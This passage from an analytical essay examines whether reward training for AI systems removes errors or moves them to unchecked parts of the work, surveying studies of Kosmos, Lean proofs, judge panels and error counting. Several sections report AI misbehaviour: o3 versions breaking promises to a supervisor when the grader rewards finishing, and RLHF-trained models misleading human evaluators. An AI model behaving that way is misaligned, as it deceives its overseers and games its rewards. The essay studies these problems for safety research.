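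The medical gain could be due to chance. Most settings had only one training run, but the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same form of dropout, and its medical scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The model scored 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The science result is larger, so it is more convincing.

Dropout mainly helps with judge errors, because it makes each one a less reliable source of reward. It adds no penalty for faults that the rubric never mentions. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so these tests can't show whether readers would prefer the answers. FORK addresses omissions more directly but needs many more judgments per answer.

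### Policies that follow their grader

In all these experiments, a policy could discover judge errors by trial and error, without representing the judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more generally whether a model acts on information about what its grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

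They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
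|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what the grader was said to reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested preferences about coding style. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership, though the trend was weak or mixed in some of the 14 evaluations. Preferences attributed to users and leadership gained little influence over each other, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

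Exploiting a grader may strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the documents changed how often the model used the grader's supposed style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

They did not test interpretation or caveats, and a released model would normally have had safety training. But if a policy like this wrote the discount report, it might mention how the stores were chosen only when it predicted that a grader would check for it. Adding a criterion to the rubric would then put the caveat into graded reports, but the developer would still not know whether the policy includes caveats that no rubric covers.

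## Where do the errors sit in partly checked scientific work?

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on its findings. Every statement in a report cites either code the system ran or a published paper. A reader can rerun the code behind a number, but no program can confirm that the number supports the conclusion drawn from it.

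In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers the system had cited.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Findings from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
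| Interpretations that combine findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |

Interpretations made up 19% of the statements but 38% of the errors. They were wrong nearly three times as often as data results, but the reports contained far more data results, so there were eight errors of each kind. The paper gives only percentages, but these are the only counts that fit them.

If the statements were independent, a gap as large as the one between interpretations and data results would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the statements came from only three reports, and one bad line of reasoning can make several of them wrong, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The gap between interpretations and literature findings is not statistically significant.

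The scientists also tested the three kinds of statement differently. They redid the analysis to check a data result, but for an interpretation they assumed that the surrounding results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed. An interpretation could therefore pass even if it was based on a wrong number. If each interpretation relied on a single data result, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about half (0.579 × 0.855) would have both a sound inference and a correct basis. But the scientists could also refute an interpretation that might turn out to be true, because the report gave too little support for it.

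### What the interpretive errors looked like

One report compared the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled with those of mice kept warm. Within one class of lipids, the share containing polyunsaturated fats was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodeling its membranes to adapt to the cold, which could help preserve their function. The evaluator rejected this because a difference of one percentage point might be too small to matter, and because the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%.

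The same research also contained an error in a data result. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the warm mice, but when the evaluator recalculated it, the correlation was weak and not significant, apparently because the system had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Anyone who repeats that calculation correctly will find the mistake, whereas repeating the lipid comparison would just return 31.0% and 30.0% again.

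Mitchener and colleagues suspect that most of the interpretive errors arose because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noted that its claims tended to be too strong. In the mouse study, Kosmos ruled out that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. The dataset recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it, so the data could not show whether Kosmos was right. Kosmos left out a caveat about how the data were collected, just as the discount report omits that managers chose whether to join.

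Errors can also enter when the system chooses which results to report. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. A report has three or four discoveries, each based on eight or nine of these tasks, so it draws on at most about 36 of the 202 tasks. If there were no real effects and each of the 166 analyses made one test at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would still come out significant, enough for one discovery. A scientist who reran those eight on the same data would get the same numbers. Mitchener and colleagues reduced this risk by testing some of the discoveries they present on independent datasets, but the 85.5% figure measures only whether results reproduce on the original data.

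### Testing Kosmos against chance

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited Kosmos in *When AI Does Science* by rebuilding its analyses of three problems in radiation biology. They compared each claimed pattern with a null model, which shows how strong a pattern would appear by chance. If Kosmos claimed that five genes predicted how cells respond to radiation, they repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes.

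| Claim | Result of the audit | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate the p53 damage response | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses a group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
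| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is guessing) | 1.7% | Uncertain |

Nusrat and Nusrat call the last claim uncertain because its two measures give conflicting results. The twelve genes ranked patients by risk better than almost all random gene sets, but 37% of random sets showed an equally large difference in risk. Many gene sets predict cancer outcomes because they track how fast cells divide, so the finding may be a familiar pattern that Kosmos presented as new.

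The first claim failed because the sample was too small, which the correlation alone doesn't show. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings, in either direction, would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time. A conventional test on these data could never have supported the claim at the 5% level, and Kosmos should have reported this limitation.

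Even the success is less secure than the verdict suggests. About 39 in every 10,000 random genes (0.39%) do as well as CDO1, so a system that searched the whole dataset for strong correlations would probably find such a gene, which would then pass this test. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge reusing the data Kosmos had analyzed. Kosmos had also proposed CDO1 as an upstream regulator, a gene that helps control the response. The audit supports the correlation but leaves this causal claim open, because a correlation across 16 cell lines can't establish it.

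### Why this doesn't show that errors moved

These evaluations measured Kosmos's errors at only one time, so they can't show whether the errors moved. Kosmos was right in about 85% of its data results and 58% of its interpretations. If an earlier version had been right in 70% and 45%, these figures would be consistent with spillover, because both would have improved. If it had been right in 70% of both, they would suggest relocation, because interpretations would have got worse while data results improved. Mitchener and colleagues did not evaluate an earlier version, and they discuss training Kosmos in "scientific taste" only as a future possibility.

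Interpretation may simply be harder, for people as well as for AI systems. The evaluators did not assess statements from human-written papers, so there is no human baseline for the 42% of interpretations they rejected. A baseline can change the conclusion considerably, as the human-written patches did in METR's study of code.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models with people, and newer models with older ones. They examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. For example, a summary might turn "the drug reduced pain in this trial" into "the drug reduces pain". Each word may be traceable to the source, but the summary no longer limits the finding to that trial.

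Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for model-written summaries as for human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, as we would expect if errors were moving to the unchecked parts of the work. But the models differed in many ways besides any reward for checkable answers, such as how developers trained them to please users. All of them are also now old.

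### What a proof checker leaves out

In mathematics, the line between the checked and unchecked parts can be unusually sharp. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has every step verified down to the basic rules of logic. Lean does this by computer. If Lean's small core of code is sound, a proof it accepts does prove the formal statement at the top of the file. But a person or a model still has to translate the original theorem into that statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful.

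Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how an error can sit in the formal statement. The theorem is that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A short Lean version that omits the word "positive" compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. If a model can prove only a few of the faithful statements, selecting the statements with accepted proofs can raise the share that are unfaithful.

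Suppose a model translates 100 open problems into Lean. It translates 80 faithfully but mistranslates 10 into false statements and 10 into trivially easy ones. It then proves all the easy ones, none of the false ones, and some of the faithful ones.

| Faithful statements it can prove | Accepted proofs | Accepted proofs of an unfaithful statement |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (60 statements) | 70 | 14% |
| 30% (24 statements) | 34 | 29% |
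| 5% (4 statements) | 14 | 71% |

Before selection, 20% of the statements were unfaithful. The number of unfaithful statements falls from 20 to 10 in every row, but their share of the selected statements rises in the last two rows. The proof check therefore concentrates translation errors most when the problems are hardest. Reinforcement learning could worsen the problem if the model writes both the statement and the proof, because weaker statements make the reward easier to earn. A developer can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, or discourage it by adding a model judge that compares the translation with the original.

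OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 gives some idea of how often the formal and informal results differ. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so these are gaps in coverage, and the papers' theorems may well be correct. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could still wrongly infer that its main theorem was checked.

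Three of the 722 papers have been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean removes such errors. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three retractions would all fall in that group by chance at least one time in six.

Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. If a definition had replaced one of these groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem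 would probably be false. A definition that admitted too many groups would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

### When the proof and the paper differ

A formal proof can also be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean, and the AI system only has to produce any proof that compiles. In the second, the system must translate the whole text faithfully, including the argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written argument works, because the system can depart from it wherever that helps the code compile.

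Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The result is that a smooth fluid, initially at rest and driven by an outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time. Hales lists it as "forced blowup". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the Lean code removes the need to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. That is reasonable for the theorem if its formal statement is faithful, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds are therefore relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

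They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can faithfully translate every possible text. The proof doesn't show how often translations of real papers go wrong, so the argument that this is a problem in practice depends on their examples of mistranslation.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The most thorough public audit of an AI-written formal proof concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI submitted a Lean proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, and a committee of five outside experts reviewed it. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions matched the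 standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal one.

By November 25 they had found that the formal theorem OpenAI at first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have revealed this, since a proof of a weak theorem is still a valid proof. Douglas and colleagues then formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The construction had been right all along, but the original theorem was not enough to show it. If the construction had been wrong in a way that the weaker theorem allowed, Lean would have accepted that proof too.

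The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it, regardless of who discovered it. A separate program could confirm that the works a paper cites exist, but it would need knowledge of the field to notice that an important one was missing, which took specialists in the case of Yang–Mills theory.

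Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short, fixed delay before release is valuable because it lets experts publish the proof with an account of what it establishes. They also accepted that the physics community should decide on any such policy. In the meantime, they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew about.

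## Are the remaining errors harder to find, and how can they be counted?

It took a panel of specialists to notice that OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was too weak. Most AI outputs get a few minutes from one reader. If training removes only the errors that such a reader would have caught, the remaining errors will be harder to find, even if there are fewer of them.

### Do explanations help readers catch wrong answers?

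Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps someone tell if its answer is right. They call this error verifiability. A rater judges each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The answers then fall into four groups:

- wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation
- wrong answers that the rater rejected without it
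- right answers that the rater rejected without it
- right answers that the rater accepted without it

The metric, v_bal, is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. If the accuracies are 0.60, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.98, v_bal is 0.82. Because the groups count equally, a rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

The raters were three small language models, and they agreed moderately well with 19 students in a test on 40 maths problems. The explanations didn't help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them.

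Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five benchmarks, and the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. The scores differed mostly on the wrong answers, as in these results from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions.

| Model | Right answers | v_bal | Wrong answers caught, if first accepted | Wrong answers caught, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 0.65 | 48% | 84% |
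| Tulu 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.65 | 32% | 84% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.54 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.56 | 5% | 28% |

After reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations, the raters accepted nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers they would have rejected without them. This is partly due to the test design, because the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but not an explained one. But the same design was used for every model, so it doesn't explain the gap between models.

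This might be partly because stronger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on harder questions, which any rater would struggle to judge. Sorting the answers by the verdict the rater gave without the explanation corrects for this only roughly. Some of the scores also rest on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 got about three of the 200 questions wrong on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest v_bal on that benchmark and was right 90% of the time, so a model's answers can be both accurate and verifiable.

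A lower catch rate also doesn't have to mean more undetected errors. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Tulu got 11.8% of the answers wrong and the raters missed at least about 23% of those, or 2.7% of all its answers. Qwen3 got only 2.2% wrong, so it would have fewer undetected errors than Tulu even if the raters had missed every one. On MMLU, either Grok-4 or Tulu could have more undetected errors. They made up between 23% and 26% of Grok-4's answers and between 6% and 25% of Tulu's, depending on how Tulu's wrong answers divide between the two groups.

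### Which stage of training makes errors harder to catch?

Zhu and colleagues also tested Tulu and OLMo at four stages of training. They concluded that verifiability stayed flat or got worse as accuracy rose, but in their detailed results, v_bal was 0.05 to 0.13 higher at the end of training than at the start for both models on all four benchmarks. Almost all of the gain, however, came from raters getting better at accepting right answers. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from their results, with the two groups of wrong answers weighted equally.

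| Stage | Tulu: right answers | Tulu: wrong answers caught | OLMo: right answers | OLMo: wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 29% | 72% | 24% | 72% |
| After imitating good answers | 48% | 71% | 40% | 75% |
| After direct preference optimization | 58% | 67% | 48% | 71% |
| Final model | 60% | 69% | 48% | 73% |

Direct preference optimization lowered the catch rate in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers. During RLVR, the last training stage for both models, the catch rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 3 points. The changes are small and each benchmark had 200 questions, but they suggest that training on preferences made errors harder to catch and that training on answers scored by a check did not.

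Over the whole of training, wrong answers became so much rarer that undetected errors fell too. If the two groups of wrong answers are equally large, the share of answers that were wrong and that the raters missed fell from about 20% to 13% in both models.

All of this concerns errors in the checked part. The raters had to decide whether an answer was wrong, and the unchecked explanation might help them tell. The study doesn't test whether a reader would notice an unsound causal claim next to a correct estimate, which is the harder problem in the discount report.

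Zhu and colleagues also tried to make explanations more useful. Rewriting them in a more formal, structured or simple style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the model's least confident explanations sound less certain. Adding new information did help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 fact-checked each claim and the rewritten explanation flagged the doubtful ones, v_bal rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions. For maths, pointing out where the answer disagreed with the model's other attempts was enough to help. A developer who already pays for a model judge could therefore show readers which claims it flags as doubtful, as well as using its scores in training.

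### Do people miss more errors after training?

The best-known evidence that training a model can make people worse at catching its errors comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small, now long-outdated models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People then judged the outputs under a time limit, without knowing whether they came from the trained or the untrained model. On items that both models got wrong, the share of outputs that people accepted was higher for the trained model, by 24.1 percentage points for the story questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

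In the programming experiment, each problem had about 34 tests on average, but the reward depended only on the two simplest. The researchers chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training therefore removed the faults that the evaluators knew how to find. The remaining wrong programs passed simple tests, so the evaluators learned little from their tests. A reader who checks the discount report only by recalculating the 12% would likewise learn little about its remaining errors.

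The trained model's programs were also less readable, which made them harder to inspect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, training misled people much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the story experiment, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. Chandna and colleagues reran one version of this experiment with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while it had barely changed in the original.

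They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they examined the programming experiment only briefly. In that experiment, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. So the story result is weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more relevant to partial checks and has fewer known faults, but nobody has shown how large the effect would be without those faults.

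### Does a passed check make readers trust the rest?

Readers might also catch fewer errors because they know part of the report has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found something similar with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*, where they showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false headlines. When half of the false ones carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them, people rated the other false headlines slightly more accurate, at 0.229 instead of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the participants who were asked, about a fifth thought headlines without a warning had been verified.

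A second experiment used a more conspicuous "FALSE" stamp and asked people what they would share. They were willing to share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when no headlines had stamps. But when some true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than with no stamps. With both stamps in use, people could tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked.

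Later experiments found the same pattern with AI-generated images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 people in Germany a series of social media posts and labelled half of the AI-generated images. The labels made those images seem less authentic and the unlabelled images slightly more authentic, with the increase about a fifth the size of the decrease. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some images also made the others seem more authentic.

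Which of these results applies to an AI report depends on which labels the reader sees. A citation checker that marks only unsupported sentences works like the warnings, so it may make the unmarked sentences more believable. A "figures verified" note is more like the "TRUE" stamp and might make readers a little more careful with everything else, particularly if they are also told that nobody has checked the interpretation.

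The comparison is limited because headlines come from many sources, while a report has one author. A reader who learns that the estimate is right may therefore conclude that the author is competent and trust the causal claim more. The effects on headlines were also small, whereas the reader would have to become half as likely to catch a wrong causal claim to cancel the benefit of removing every wrong estimate from the discount reports.

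Researchers could directly and cheaply test whether a "figures verified" note makes the remaining errors harder to find. They could plant unsound interpretations in data-analysis reports, give half of the readers a version with the note, and compare how many planted errors each group finds.

### Do more judges help?

If readers miss errors, a developer can add more model judges, but this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on 2,458 rubric criteria covering long research reports and records of coding agents at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were all fairly accurate, but on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding records. This low overlap favors a panel of different models over several votes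 from one. Peng and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of repeated votes by a single judge came from the first three to five, since more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

They did not test a mixed panel, but its error rate can be roughly estimated. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 8% of the criteria, and any two have a 16.1% overlap, meaning the number of errors they share divided by the number that either makes. Any two judges would then both be wrong on about 2.2% of the criteria, and a majority vote of the three would be wrong on between 2.2% and 6.7%. That is better than 8%, though possibly not by much. Even with this low overlap, the judges' errors are far from independent, since two judges with independent errors would both be wrong on only 0.64% of the criteria.

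The overlap figures also combine wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often rejected work that met the criterion, while the other two judges more often accepted work that didn't. These two mistakes can't occur on the same piece of work, which keeps the overlap low. But only wrong acceptances leave errors undetected, and the judges may overlap more on those than on mistakes overall.

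A mixed panel can even accept more wrong answers than a single judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on a model's answers to the MATH-500 problems. A single judge, chosen at random, accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4%. The vote also accepted more of the right answers, 95.5% compared with 93.1%, so the extra calls barely changed how often the system ended up with a right answer.

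This happens because a majority vote amplifies the judges' most common verdict. If three quarters of the judges accept a wrong answer, a single random judge accepts it 75% of the time, but a majority of nine accepts it about 95% of the time. If only a quarter accept it, the acceptance rate drops from 25% to 5%. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, and nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter.

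A developer therefore has to measure a panel's shared mistakes on the task in question, using a sample of outputs whose errors are already known. To find the errors in interpretation and caveats, the developer has to pay experts.

### How to estimate the errors nobody has found

Experts miss errors too, but there are two ways to estimate how many. One is to plant some errors. Suppose a researcher adds 20 unsound causal claims to a set of discount reports, and an auditor who doesn't know about them finds 15 of the planted errors and 30 real ones. The auditor caught 75% of the planted errors. If the auditor also caught 75% of the real ones, there are 30/0.75 = 40 real errors, and the auditor missed 10.

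Planting errors to estimate how many real ones an auditor missed works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to invent noticeable errors, so the auditor may catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the auditor found 30 real errors and these were only half of the total, 30 more remain. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting errors that models made in earlier reports and that took an expert a long time to find.

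The other way is to have two reviewers read the same reports without consulting each other. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 12 errors are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the errors, then B's 24 are 40% of the total:

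total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so they missed an estimated 18. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate quite uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 42 to 75 for the total number of errors.

The bigger problem is that both reviewers are likely to miss the same errors. The calculation assumes that B's chance of finding an error is the same whether or not A found it. Suppose there are really 100 errors, 40 obvious and 60 subtle:

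| | Errors | A finds | B finds | Both find (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 26 | 18 | 11.7 |
| Subtle | 60 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 24 | 12.1 |

The reviewers' lists are the same length as before and overlap by about the same amount, so the estimate is again 60. But the reviewers have missed 58 errors, not the 18 that the estimate implies. Even if neither copies from the other, both easily find the obvious errors, so their lists overlap a lot and their coverage looks better than it is. Estimating obvious and subtle errors separately would solve the problem in principle, but two reviewers will usually have no subtle errors in common, and then the formula gives no answer. Planting subtle errors is a better way to measure how many such errors the reviewers catch.

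Two model judges would give a low estimate for the same reason, since they share more errors than chance would predict. The estimate can also be too high. If six of the errors that only A reported are not real errors, the total falls from 60 to 24 × 24 / 12 = 48, so someone has to settle the disputed cases before calculating the total. Reviewers who look for different things, such as a statistician and a retail expert, will find few of the same errors, which also raises the estimate.

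Agreement between reviewers can't rule out shared mistakes. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of people labelled every criterion and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the cases where the groups disagreed, so a mistake made by both groups would have stayed in the final labels.

### An experiment that could separate reduction from relocation

A developer could use these methods to find out how each kind of reward affects errors. The experiment needs four versions of one model: the untrained original and three copies, one trained on the check alone, one on the judge alone, and one on the hybrid reward. The copies should use the same prompts and the same total compute, including the judge's compute. The developer should also repeat each kind of training several times, because runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

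Simulated data would make the audit much easier. The researchers could write a program that generates store sales and decides which managers join the discount, so they would know that the discount caused, say, 4 points of the 12% rise. The policy and the training judge would be given only the sales data. The auditors would also have the true effect, so they could tell for certain whether "the discount caused the rise" overstates it, though framing would still be a matter of opinion.

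All four versions then write reports on new datasets. Some reports contain planted errors. At least two experts examine every part of each report without knowing which version wrote it. A separate group of ordinary readers gets a realistic amount of time with the same reports, which shows how many errors go undetected in use.

The following invented results, in errors per 100 reports, show why all four versions are necessary.

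| Version | Wrong estimates | Errors in judged parts | Errors in unscored parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Check only | 5 | 40 | 20 | 65 |
| Judge only | 30 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 20 | 35 | 60 |

Here the check alone causes only a composition effect. The hybrid reward gives the lowest total, but errors in the unscored parts rise from 20 to 35. The judge-only version shows that the judge alone accounts for 10 of those 15 extra errors. The other 5 appear only when the judge and the check are combined. Comparing just the untrained and hybrid versions would reveal the same rise but not its source. An audit of only the judged parts would find that their errors had halved and miss the rise.

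Whether the hybrid version is better for readers depends on how many errors they catch in each part. If they catch 90% of wrong estimates, 30% of errors in the judged parts and 10% of errors in the unscored parts, they miss 49 errors per 100 reports from the untrained version and 46 from the hybrid. Undetected errors then fall by only about 6%, even though total errors fall by a third.

The main obstacle is the cost of experts. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours to label their 2,458 criteria twice, or about six minutes per verdict, and they priced this work at $49 an hour. If two experts each gave five verdicts per report, detecting a rise in wrong causal claims from 20% to 35% would take 135 reports for each of the four versions, which is about 540 hours of work and $26,000. Detecting a rise from 20% to 24% would take about 1,500 reports per version, 6,000 hours and $294,000. Using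 the same datasets for all four versions should reduce these numbers somewhat, because differences in difficulty between datasets would cancel out.
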